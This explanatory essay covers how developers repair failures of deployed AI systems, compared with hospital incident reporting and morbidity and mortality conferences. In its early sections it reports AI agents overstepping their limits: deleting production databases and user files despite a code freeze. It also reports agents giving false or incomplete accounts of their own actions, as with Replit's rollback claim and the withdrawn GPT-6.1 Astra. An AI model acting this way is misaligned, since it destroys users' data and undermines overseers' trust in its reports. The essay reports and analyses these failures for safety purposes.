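# How Failures of Deployed AI Systems Lead to Lasting Changes in Behaviour

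## How a deployed AI system can learn from a failure

An AI system is deployed once people use it for real work, outside its developer's tests. An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm, or behaved in a way that its developer did not intend and that could have caused harm. Developers respond to incidents with repairs, which range from adding one sentence of instructions to training a new model. Some repairs last, while others are lost at the next update. Hospitals have faced a similar problem for about a century. They review their own complications and deaths, and researchers have studied when those reviews improve care.

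In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text, deleted a live company database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the agent under a "code freeze", a standing order not to change anything in the running system (Fortune, 2025). The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent's replies then wrongly stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

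The agent also apologized, but that could not prevent the failure from recurring, because its next session would start from the same model. Lemkin learned to distrust such replies, but that helps only one customer. According to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced within 72 hours that the company would automatically separate the development database, on which an app is built, from the production database, which holds live data. In November 2026, Replit's documentation still described this separation, under which the agent can read a copy of the production data but cannot modify the original. A narrower risk of data loss remains when a user publishes an app. Once the user approves them, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database are applied to the production database, and a renamed column loses its data if the user does not confirm the renaming.

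### Why a logged failure teaches the model nothing by itself

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In ordinary use, the computer uses these weights to calculate a reply to the conversation but doesn't change them. Even if a failure is logged, the model will still respond to the same input with the same probabilities as before.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which proposes a store of written skills for agents, attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) stresses a different problem, the loss of certification. A released model accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes outside approval. All of that evidence is about one exact set of weights, so strictly speaking it no longer applies once the weights change.

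One exception is *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), a research system that updates weights during use. It stores records of an agent's attempts and trains on them repeatedly in the background. On the adversarial task tested, this training carried over to later situations better than placing past experience in the model's input, and the agent forgot less. Even in such a system, something has to mark a recorded attempt as a failure before training can make that behaviour less likely.

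### Where developers can make a repair

Fixing a failure for everyone else requires changing a specific part of the product or of the process that makes the next model. The speeds below are typical.

| Place | How fast it acts | Whom it reaches | Whether it survives the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions from the operator | Hours to days | Users of that product | The text does; its effect may not |
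| External memory: text stored outside the weights and brought back later | The next session | The user or team that owns the memory | Yes, if the new model reads and follows it |
| Output filter: a separate program that blocks bad replies | Days | Everyone whose traffic passes through it | Yes, while it stays switched on |
| Product design: permissions, defaults, undo | Days to months | Everyone who keeps the protection on | Usually, since it does not depend on the model |
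| Training data and reward signals | Weeks to months | Everyone who uses the new weights | Only if the developer trains for it again |
| Release tests | The next release | Everyone a failing model would have reached | Yes, if the test stays and its result counts |
| Withdrawing or withholding a model | Hours to days | All of that model's users | No; the successor needs its own decision |

Developers often start with the fix they can make fastest. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of complaints about its coding agent Codex, describes a model that sometimes deleted and re-created files when it failed to apply an edit. OpenAI planned to start limiting risky sequences of edits within a week and to address the tendency itself in future models.

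An instruction is quick to write, but Lemkin's code freeze was already an instruction. Safety researchers in medicine would call it a weak action because it relies on somebody complying. A filter does not rely on the model's compliance, though it can hide what the model would do without the filter. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that every version with full safeguards refused requests for help in evading screening. When the separate biological classifiers were off, an early version rarely refused, although comparable test versions of earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the early version had lost a behaviour trained into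 earlier models.

Product design can block a harmful action, as Replit's barrier does, but the protection is weak if users can turn it off. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max says that, by default, file edits are confined to the user's current project and network access is off, but users can loosen these limits. In July 2026 a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted most of the files in the home directory of the investor Matt Shumer, according to his report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, explained that such deletions were most common when users had given the agent full access and run it without a sandbox, which limits what a program can access (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the model would try to redefine $HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder,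 and would then delete the real home folder by mistake.

To change what the model itself tends to do, a developer has to change its weights, and there are two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs paired with the replies it wants and adjusts the weights in small steps to make those replies more probable. An example drawn from the Replit case might pair a session under a code freeze with a reply that asks permission. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes this kind of training on real coding tasks, intended to produce code that suits human preferences, follows instructions and passes its tests. Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't need somebody who can write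 the right answer, only a way to recognise it, but it also strengthens any unwanted behaviour that happens to score well.

OpenAI used the second method against data loss. Its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made in the middle of a task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. This training addressed only one way of destroying a user's work. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of version 5.4 described asking for unneeded project files to be deleted and losing about 700 GB from across the drive. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, which gives the rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulation as 0.019% for GPT-5.6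 Sol, about six times the 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published these figures before users of GPT-5.6 lost files.

A measurement like that protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, adds that it took actions without permission and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Tests can also draw on failures that users have already reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of factual errors in "cases flagged by users", and the following month's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same heading.

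### Six steps from a failure to a lasting change

Choosing where to make the repair is one step of a longer process: detect the failure, select it for attention, diagnose it, act, check the result and carry the lesson forward. A failure at the hosting company Railway in April 2026 shows most of these steps. An AI agent working for a customer deleted that customer's production database. A public post about it spread quickly, so the failure was detected and selected for attention. Abdelwahab gives Railway's diagnosis in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token, a stored key, that gave access to the customer's whole account. It sent a delete command through Railway's programming interface, which deleted the database immediately, whereas the company's website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The command also made the backups look unavailable.

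Railway recovered the data and gave the programming interface the same 48-hour delay. It postponed a second fix, a clearer way to choose how much access each token grants. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records both the delay and the incident that prompted it, so an engineer who later finds the delay inconvenient can learn why it exists.

Diagnosis matters because one incident can have several causes. Replit's agent had access to live data, which explains the deletion. According to SaaStr, the agent also had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would explain its false statement about the rollback. Separating the databases does not prevent that kind of false statement.

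The lesson from a failure also has to reach other companies' systems. Replit's fix was nine months old when Railway's customer lost a database, but it could not have prevented that loss because it protected only Replit's users. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* followed in October. Later models from the same company can also fail in a similar way. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for the damage. These individual reports do not show whether such failures are becoming more or less common per use.

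A durable change is a lower failure rate that persists across users, contexts and later versions without unacceptable regressions. A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable and became worse after an update. Regressions matter because some repairs prevent a failure by also blocking useful behaviour. For example, an agent that refused every deletion would never wipe a database, but it also couldn't clear out a folder when a user asked.

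### How many clean conversations prove a repair

Railway can check its repair directly by deleting a test volume and seeing whether the undo works. A repair inside the model only changes the probability of a failure, so checking it requires counting how often the failure occurs over many trials.

After n conversations in a row without a particular fault, the 95% upper bound on the fault's rate is about 3/n. If the fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, each independent of the others, the chance that n in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications. According to *Exploring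 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require it when a trial has not turned up a particular side effect.

If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 conversations and the developer changes nothing, there is still about a 37% chance that it won't appear in the next 10,000. Showing that the rate has fallen, at the usual 95% standard, takes about 30,000 conversations without the fault. Showing that it has halved takes 60,000, and showing a tenfold reduction takes 300,000. These figures apply only if the old rate is known. If the evidence for it is a single failure in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, and 30,000 conversations without the fault may not be evidence of improvement.

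Faults this rare still matter at scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate, so a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations would be expected 100 times in a million. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma, one of the models tested, failed to refuse in 14.14% of its outputs. These outputs count as failures under the wider definitions but not under the strictest, which includes only harmful content. A developer who chooses the definition after seeing the results can therefore make almost any repair look effective.

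The harder problem is that failures may not be independent of one another. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems and found that the errors clustered. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7, and in two others, with different models, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of failures. Although the problems were simple and the models small, the same difficulty applies to checking generally, because a clean run that never includes the trigger is almost no evidence about how the system handles it. The paper proposes learning which inputs tend to fail, sampling those heavily, and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. At best, this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156.

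Conversations from the same user also tend to be alike. If 30,000 conversations without a failure come from 300 customers who each repeat much the same task 100 times, the effective sample size may be closer to 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

Replaying the conversation that failed tests the input that triggered the failure, but a single replay is a weak test. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of one small model's responses, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A prompt that fails that often will pass a single replay about 19 times in 20. It takes about 53 replays without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate has dropped below 5.5%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes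 the same point about whole test sets, where prompts that have passed the same number of tests without failing can have quite different chances of failing next time.

A count of clean conversations is also reliable only if somebody would have noticed a bad one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a claim of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If one in ten users who encounter a fault reports it, 30,000 conversations without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 3,000 that someone has checked and found clean.

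## Incident reporting in hospitals and in AI

For more than twenty years, hospitals have asked staff to report failures, using systems modelled on those in aviation. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) illustrates the original hope with the example of a defective "orange wire". If somebody finds it in one type of aircraft, the whole industry can act on it quickly. In the same way, nurses and doctors would report mishaps, somebody would investigate the risk, and other hospitals would apply the lesson.

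Airlines had routinely investigated serious accidents for decades before they added incident reporting. Their incident reports typically go to a safety team that is independent of line managers and answers to the board. Macrae argues that hospitals copied the forms and databases without building the teams of investigators that made them useful in aviation.

England and Wales set up a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, in 2003. By 2015 it was collecting more than 1.5 million incidents a year, according to *Patient safety's missing link* (Hibbert, Healey and colleagues, 2016). Its successor in England, Learn from Patient Safety Events, fully replaced it in June 2024. Staff recorded about 1.69 million events, about 97% of them incidents, in the second half of 2025 alone, according to NHS England's *Quarter 2 2025/26* and *Quarter 3 2025/26*. That is roughly twice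 the earlier rate, but the increase could mean that staff report more, that more goes wrong, or both. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* explains that hospitals must connect to the new system, but most reporting remains voluntary.

Voluntary reports miss most of the harm to hospital patients. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) compared one large English hospital's reports with the case notes of 1,006 admissions. Nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors then examined every record that had at least one. The doctors found that patients had come to harm in 110 admissions, of which the reporting system had picked up six, or 5%. When harmless incidents were included, the system had picked up 54 of 324, or 17%.

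This was only one hospital, but it reported more to the national system than most, and studies elsewhere had similar findings. A comparison across one Canadian province, cited in *Incident reporting systems*, found that 15% of the incidents reviewers identified in patients' charts had been reported. The Joint Commission's *Interactive voice response system improves reporting of adverse events at hospital* (2021) puts the reporting rate for adverse events at under 10%. In maternity care, staff's reasons for not reporting include fear of punishment, heavy workloads and never hearing what came of a report, according to the *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*.

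### Counting reports instead of investigating them

Macrae does not think hospitals should respond by collecting more reports, because they already put too much effort into gathering and charting them and too little into finding out what happened. A report that a patient received somebody else's medicine is enough to start an investigation, and any further details on the form may be wrong. Falls, for example, made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national system. When a hospital keeps receiving reports of the same problem, its staff are reporting well but it is learning little from them. If those reports become rarer, the hospital can't tell from the numbers whether it has fixed the problem or staff have stopped reporting it.

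Kaveh Shojania, a patient safety researcher at the University of Toronto, had made a similar case in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011). Falls are common and their risk factors are well known, so Shojania would record those factors on a checklist and save full investigations for rare, potentially catastrophic events. Those investigations need to start quickly, because staff forget what happened during the weeks or months a report takes to reach the right person. Shojania recommends that an expert look at even the briefest description within 24 to 48 hours and decide how much investigation the event deserves. The amount of harm should not determine that decision, because investigators can learn as much about a faulty system from a near miss as from a death.

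Shojania thinks the hardest part is fixing the problems. A hospital can send a memo or arrange another training session, but changing how everyone identifies patients takes the whole institution's effort. Shojania doubted that a hospital could make even 40 changes like that a year. Robert Wachter, who conducted the interview, said that his own hospital received 15,000 reports a year. If a campaign raises the number of reports and nothing gets fixed, staff lose interest. Shojania's team was also interviewing staff at 30 to 40 Canadian hospitals and finding that most investigated each incident in isolation. They often relied on one person's memory to notice that the same thing had happened two years earlier.

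Research on the effects of reporting gives this critique some support. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, reviewed 43 studies, 35 of which examined what changed as a result of reporting. Some hospitals had changed their procedures, but there was little evidence that patients did better. Part of the reason is that many hospitals never checked. Two in London, for example, introduced many new policies without evaluating their effect on safety. The review therefore shows that few studies have found reporting to work, which doesn't establish that it fails.

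In one of the more encouraging examples of lasting repairs, a surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore gave "good catch" awards to staff who reported hazards and helped to prevent them. The scheme began in 2007, and in 2012 the improvements linked to 25 of the 29 awards were still in place. One of these, the removal of vials of high-concentration heparin (a blood thinner), made one kind of overdose less likely. But the unit was also running other safety projects, so it could not say how much the scheme had changed its safety culture.

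### What a skilled team can find in rare reports

Hibbert and colleagues, several of whom had run large reporting systems, accept that health services have concentrated on collecting reports and neglected responding to them. But they argue that a large collection can reveal hazards too rare for any one hospital to recognise. This requires a small team of clinicians, subject specialists and experts in how people make mistakes, and the team needs a way to get hospitals to act. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a letter replying to Macrae, a group that had analysed over 50,000 written reports from primary care agrees that more reports are not the answer, but defends the value of studying them.

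In their best example, a patient had a finger amputated after staff left a tourniquet on it for about two weeks. Surgeons sometimes use a finger tourniquet to stop the blood during a minor operation. A clinical reviewer read the report and took it to a team from several specialties, which searched the national database by keyword. The search returned 149 reports, and reading them confirmed 15 relevant cases. In six of these, staff had used a surgical glove as the tourniquet. Gloves were cheap and always at hand, but their flesh colour made them easy to overlook. The medical literature contained only two case studies of the problem.

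In 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to stop using gloves as tourniquets, to buy labelled or brightly coloured tourniquets instead, and to include them in the swab count at the end of an operation. A bright tourniquet is closer to what safety researchers call a strong action, one that changes the system so that the error is harder to make.

In the three months after the alert, purchases of the proper tourniquets rose by 140% and nobody reported another injury of this kind. The purchases are the better evidence that hospitals changed. The national system had been running for about six years when the team found its 15 cases, or about one case every five months. At that rate, there was about an even chance of three months without a report even if hospitals had changed nothing.

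A feeding tube meant to run through the nose to the stomach can end up in a lung. In an earlier alert, issued in 2005, the same agency told hospitals to confirm the tube's position before using it, but the national system then received reports of 21 deaths and 79 cases of harm from fluid entering the lungs. In 12 of the deaths, staff had misread the X-ray used to confirm the position. The 2005 alert relied on staff checking correctly, and the later reports showed where the check was failing. In 2011 the agency issued a second alert, which recommended tubes that show up on X-rays, tests of staff competence and audits of whether hospitals complied.

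Reports can also increase because a repair is working. Some hospitals had been injuring men by fitting catheters made for women, which are too short. After a national alert, staff recognised the cause of bleeding and pain that had seemed unexplained, and reported it. Hibbert and colleagues therefore advise against judging an alert's success by the number of reports, and suggest using audits, purchasing records and surveys instead.

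### Public collections of AI incidents

The closest AI equivalent to a national reporting system is the AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near misses. Anyone can submit a case, but the entries are based largely on news stories and official announcements, so a failure that a developer finds internally and fixes without disclosing it will usually not appear. Hospital researchers can estimate what goes unreported by reading case notes, but outsiders cannot read an AI company's logs.

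The database also covers much more than malfunctions. In September 2026 its front page showed five incidents. Two were about police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, one about a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, and one about a knife attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Only the fifth described a mistake by an AI system, a medical transcription tool that had added a false claim about illegal drug use to an Australian patient's record.

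The AI Incident Database's roundup of entries from early 2026 grouped them mainly by the kind of harm, such as sexual deepfakes or fabricated citations. This grouping is useful for deciding which harms need regulation, but a developer trying to prevent a recurrence would need the entries grouped by cause, which news stories seldom establish.

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs another collection and adds incidents from the mainstream media every day. The OECD describes the collection's users as policy makers and researchers. Researchers also use the AI Incident Database, but it is less clear whether developers do, or whether an entry has ever led a developer to change a product. Entries often appear too late to be a developer's first warning. One of the two police cases on the front page in September 2026 had been in the news in October 2022. Replit and Railway,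 by contrast, made their repairs in direct response to a customer's deleted database.

A rising number of entries is also hard to interpret. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year over year. As with hospital reports, the increase could reflect more failures, more people using AI or more journalists covering it. The database's editors lack the power that made the tourniquet alert effective, since they cannot demand a company's logs or order a repair.

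### Whether companies tell investors about AI incidents

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must report important risks and losses to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether AI failures show up in these reports. Of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, they could link 307 to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

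| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the general language was only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases, it covered both the technology and the type of harm involved, and in the other 194 it covered only one. To check their keyword searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the bottom two rows and found no missed disclosures.

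Whether an incident is disclosed seems to depend on money and legal action. The few disclosures included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. The severity of the harm made no detectable difference, but with only seven disclosures in the top two rows, the study could have missed a large effect.

The companies may not have broken the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many AI incidents may not meet that standard. A specific rule requires listed companies to report material cyberattacks, but there is no equivalent for AI incidents. The study left out company blogs and press releases, where engineers are more likely to explain a failure. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in its sample. The study excluded another 243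 incidents because they involved private companies.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a looser test on a larger sample of 1,901 incidents, matching each one to passages about the same type of risk. Two coders checked 94 of the matches and agreed that in 89 of them the passage described the harm that had occurred. A match shows that the company discussed that type of harm, but not that it told investors about the incident. A developer looking for the cause of a failure would learn little from either kind of disclosure.

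### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Some newer laws require AI developers to report incidents directly to a public authority. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to investigate such incidents and take corrective action. This second duty has little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

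Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. For example, a developer losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, but the deletion of a customer's database does not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

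None of the three laws requires a developer to prove that its repair worked. The NHS's strongest alerts require hospitals to confirm that they have carried out specific actions by a deadline. The California and New York laws require less than this after an incident. A hospital's confirmation shows only that it made the change, so somebody still has to check whether the failure has become less common.

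## Morbidity and mortality conferences

A morbidity and mortality conference is a regular hospital meeting at which clinicians discuss complications and deaths among their own patients. American programmes that train doctors have had to hold one since 1983, according to *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). The doctors who treated the patient are often in the room, whereas people who read an incident report usually weren't there when the incident happened. Clinicians use the meeting to find out what went wrong and decide what to change, which reporting systems tend to neglect.

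### From choosing a case to the closing remarks

In the 38 studies that Xiong and colleagues reviewed, surgical departments most often met weekly and medical departments monthly. Senior doctors or a dedicated team usually chose the cases, and residents (doctors training in a specialty) most often presented them.

Some departments choose conference cases from complications that staff volunteer, and others from a registry that records complications systematically. *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery* (Slater, Sekhon and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of attempts to improve surgical conferences. Several compared the conference's cases with a national surgical registry, which generally recorded more complications and, in some hospitals, more deaths. But the conferences included patients who never had an operation, whom the registry leaves out.

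*Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews* (Joseph, Garrubba and Melder, 2017) gives a 75-minute agenda. The leader begins by reminding everyone that the discussion is confidential and concerns the system. A team then spends ten minutes reporting progress on problems from earlier conferences. Residents take 15 minutes to present the new case as a timeline and summarise the relevant research. In the longest part, a 25-minute discussion, everyone tries to work out what led to the harm. The group then sets up small teams to deal with each problem. Finally, the leader repeats the reminder about confidentiality, and the participants fill in an evaluation.

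United States law protects the confidentiality of these discussions by stopping patients' lawyers from using them to support a malpractice claim. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Conducting effective morbidity and mortality meetings for improved patient care* (2017) says every case should produce a recommendation, with somebody to carry it out, a deadline where one is needed, and a later check that it was done. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) warns against ending with advice to "be more careful next time" and recommends that the group discuss what would help people to be careful.

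The practice began in the early twentieth century, when surgeons and anaesthetists started to discuss difficult cases openly. Ernest Codman, an American surgeon, tracked complication and death rates at his own institution. Xiong and colleagues credit his "End Result System" as the first systematic record of patients and what had gone wrong in their care. Anaesthetists had their own study commissions by 1945, the date of an article cited by EMOttawa (2018), a blog by emergency physicians in Ottawa. A modern conference that discusses a few selected cases cannot show whether a complication is becoming more common, as Codman's rates could, unless somebody also counts complications.

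### What researchers have measured

Most research on morbidity and mortality conferences relies on participants' opinions. *Measuring What Matters at Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 43 studies, 29 of which used surveys. The studies evaluated conferences by the features of the meeting, participants' experiences, medical knowledge, actions for improvement or clinical outcomes.

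Participants tend to view these conferences positively. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, a survey of 698 participants in three French teaching hospitals, found that 91% were satisfied with how their conference ran. They named better and safer care as its main benefit, but they could not know how many complications their hospital would have had without the conference.

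*Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) included 16 studies, 13 of them surveys. It excluded any study that measured clinical outcomes, so it can show how standardised conferences affect the meeting and the staff, but not whether they make patients safer.

Joseph and colleagues reviewed 31 documents, five of which examined death rates, and concluded that conferences reduce deaths. However, the evidence was observational, and one person had selected most of it from a single database. Xiong and colleagues describe two of the most striking results. After one intensive care unit introduced a conference and a patient audit, cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 and deaths from 34 to 24 per 1,000. A surgical programme reported a 40% fall in deaths over four years.

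Neither result isolates the effect of the conference. The intensive care unit was also running its audit. The surgical team's programme also included report cards for individual surgeons. Slater and colleagues note that the programme led to restricted or withdrawn privileges for 3% of the surgeons, and that it had no comparison from before it began. Other studies have found no improvement in patients' outcomes, possibly because the complications were too rare for a difference to show. Rare faults in a language model are hard to count for the same reason.

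A stricter review included only studies with a control group and found 19. It linked updating the meeting's objectives, standardising parts of it and attaching it to a formal quality committee to more improvement projects. Effects on what doctors learned were inconsistent. Beaulieu-Jones, Wilson and Howard (2023) arrived at a similar list in their own systematic review, *Defining a high-quality and effective morbidity and mortality conference*. They recommend preparation before the meeting, a balance between presentation and discussion, formal channels to quality improvement and education, and an emphasis on safety culture. The reviews agree far more on these features than on whether any of them reduces harm.

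Newer studies still often assess the meeting itself. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) tested a presentation template by scoring presentations on eight qualities before and after its introduction. A clearer presentation may well help a department find the cause of a complication, but the scores don't show whether anyone then removed that cause.

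### What happens after the meeting

A better test is to track what happens to a conference's decisions. François, Prate and colleagues (2016) did this in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, which covered 59 conferences in three French university hospitals. For each conference, they read a year of documents, observed a meeting, and tracked every improvement project for a year.

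Of the 59 conferences, 42 produced a total of 282 projects and 17 produced none. Departments carried out 76% of the projects at least in part, which is better than the reputation of these meetings would suggest. But they had named a person responsible for only 53% and set a deadline for 34%. They evaluated the effect of 26%, and used a formal measure or audit for only 12%. Only eight conferences routinely checked on earlier projects at the next meeting.

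The most common type of project was writing or revising checklists, protocols and policies, which accounted for 72 of the 282 projects. Another 32 involved training, and 20 involved supplying equipment. Many of these would count as weak actions.

Conferences that used a standard slide presentation and recorded their decisions scored higher on an index of how many projects they produced and how fully they carried them out. Keeping records probably helps, because people can look up what the group promised. But the researchers found many of the projects by reading those records, so a department that recorded its decisions would have scored higher even if it had changed no more than other departments.

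de Vos and colleagues borrow the phrase "rinse and repeat" for conferences without follow-up: the presenter goes through the case, the group notes the lessons, and the next presentation begins. They suggest giving a committee the job of carrying out the plans. Myren, de Hullu and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclic workflow to improve implementation of learning points*, likewise blame weak follow-up for much of the failure, and tested a repeating workflow for putting lessons into practice in a gynaecological cancer department.

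### The Ottawa model

*Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model* (2017) describes the most ambitious attempt to build follow-up into the conference. Kwok, Calder and colleagues introduced one format across 24 clinical groups with 1,584 physicians at a teaching hospital in Ottawa between January 2013 and June 2015.

The Ottawa model has five parts. Departments select suitable cases, then analyse both errors in thinking and problems in the system. They invite staff from other professions, such as nurses, and circulate the lessons afterwards. They also need what the model calls an effector mechanism, a way to refer problems raised at the meeting to a quality committee that can act on them.

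The team scored each group's conferences out of 24 on how well they followed these parts, and the median rose from 12 to 20. The share of online survey responses that reported discussion of cognitive biases (predictable errors in thinking) rose from 37% before the change to 55% after it, and the share that reported discussion of problems in the system rose from 42% to 62%. The hospital also identified 45 action items directly from the new conferences, compared with none from the old ones.

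Of these results, the score is the weakest evidence of safer care. The team built it from the parts of the model, so a higher score mainly shows that departments adopted the model. The survey results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they surveyed people in person during the same project, 85% reported discussion of biases and 87% reported discussion of system problems. The two surveys differed by 30 points on biases, more than the 18-point improvement in the online survey.

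The 45 action items, about two per group, are more persuasive because they are decisions that could change what happens to the next patient. Some departments may have made changes under the old format that nobody recorded as action items, so the true starting point may not have been zero. The study had no comparison hospital. It measured the conferences and their decisions, and did not set out to measure complications or deaths.

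Others have since adapted the model to narrower problems. Ervin, Vitous and colleagues (2023) studied one such version, the Rescue Improvement Conference, which deals with patients who die after surgery because staff recognised a serious complication too late or responded too slowly. Because the conference focuses on one kind of failure, it is easier to see whether the same communication problem keeps coming back.

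### The conference as a ritual

The evidence that conferences prevent harm is thin, so their long survival needs another explanation. The sociologist Charles Bosk offered one in *Forgive and Remember* (1979), a study of how surgeons train. de Vos and colleagues quote his description of the conference as "putting on the hair shirt of professional responsibility", a reference to the rough garment that penitents once wore. At the conference, a senior surgeon takes the blame for a complication in front of colleagues, who accept it. In Bosk's account, surgeons forgave a trainee's honest mistakes of technique but remembered dishonesty and neglect. The conference therefore taught trainees what surgeons expected of one another, whether or not it reduced complications.

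In *Education as Culture*, Purdy and colleagues (2021) define a ritual as a prescribed, symbolic set of events that a group carries out at predictable times. Some anthropologists think rituals preserve a group's existing order, while others think they can change it. Purdy and colleagues suspect they do both. A conference that dwells on personal failings can therefore pass on a culture of shame, and a redesigned ritual might pass on a better one.

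The "Amazing and Awesome" conference, a redesign of the traditional format, reviews cases that went unusually well and looks for behaviour that others could copy. An emergency department in Canada first ran it alongside the traditional conference, and institutions in the United States, Australia and Chile followed. Participants seemed to like it, but the organisers measured little beyond their reactions. The organisers expect cultural change to take years, so it is hard to test whether the conference causes it.

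*Improving surgery* (Russell, 2021) defends the conference as, at its core, "an affirmation of the American surgical culture and heritage". Russell, who chaired a surgery department in New Mexico, accepts that attention to systems has exposed real flaws in care. But he observes that it has also turned the surgeon from the captain of the ship into a member of the crew, with less emphasis on how each person performed. Liu (2005) defends the conference as education, arguing that doctors may neglect error partly because they saw little open discussion of it during training. Trainees at a conference can also watch senior colleagues tolerate uncertainty and cope with the distress of a bad result.

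These are good reasons to hold a conference, but they are not evidence that the same failure will become rarer. A resident who hears a respected surgeon admit a mistake may become a more honest and careful doctor for the rest of their career. The next resident on that ward will still face the same confusing equipment or missing test result unless somebody has fixed the problem.

The distinction matters even more for AI because a review does not by itself change a model's weights. Surgeons remember the conference when they next operate, whereas an AI review may improve only the habits of the engineers who attend.

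### Errors that nobody calls errors

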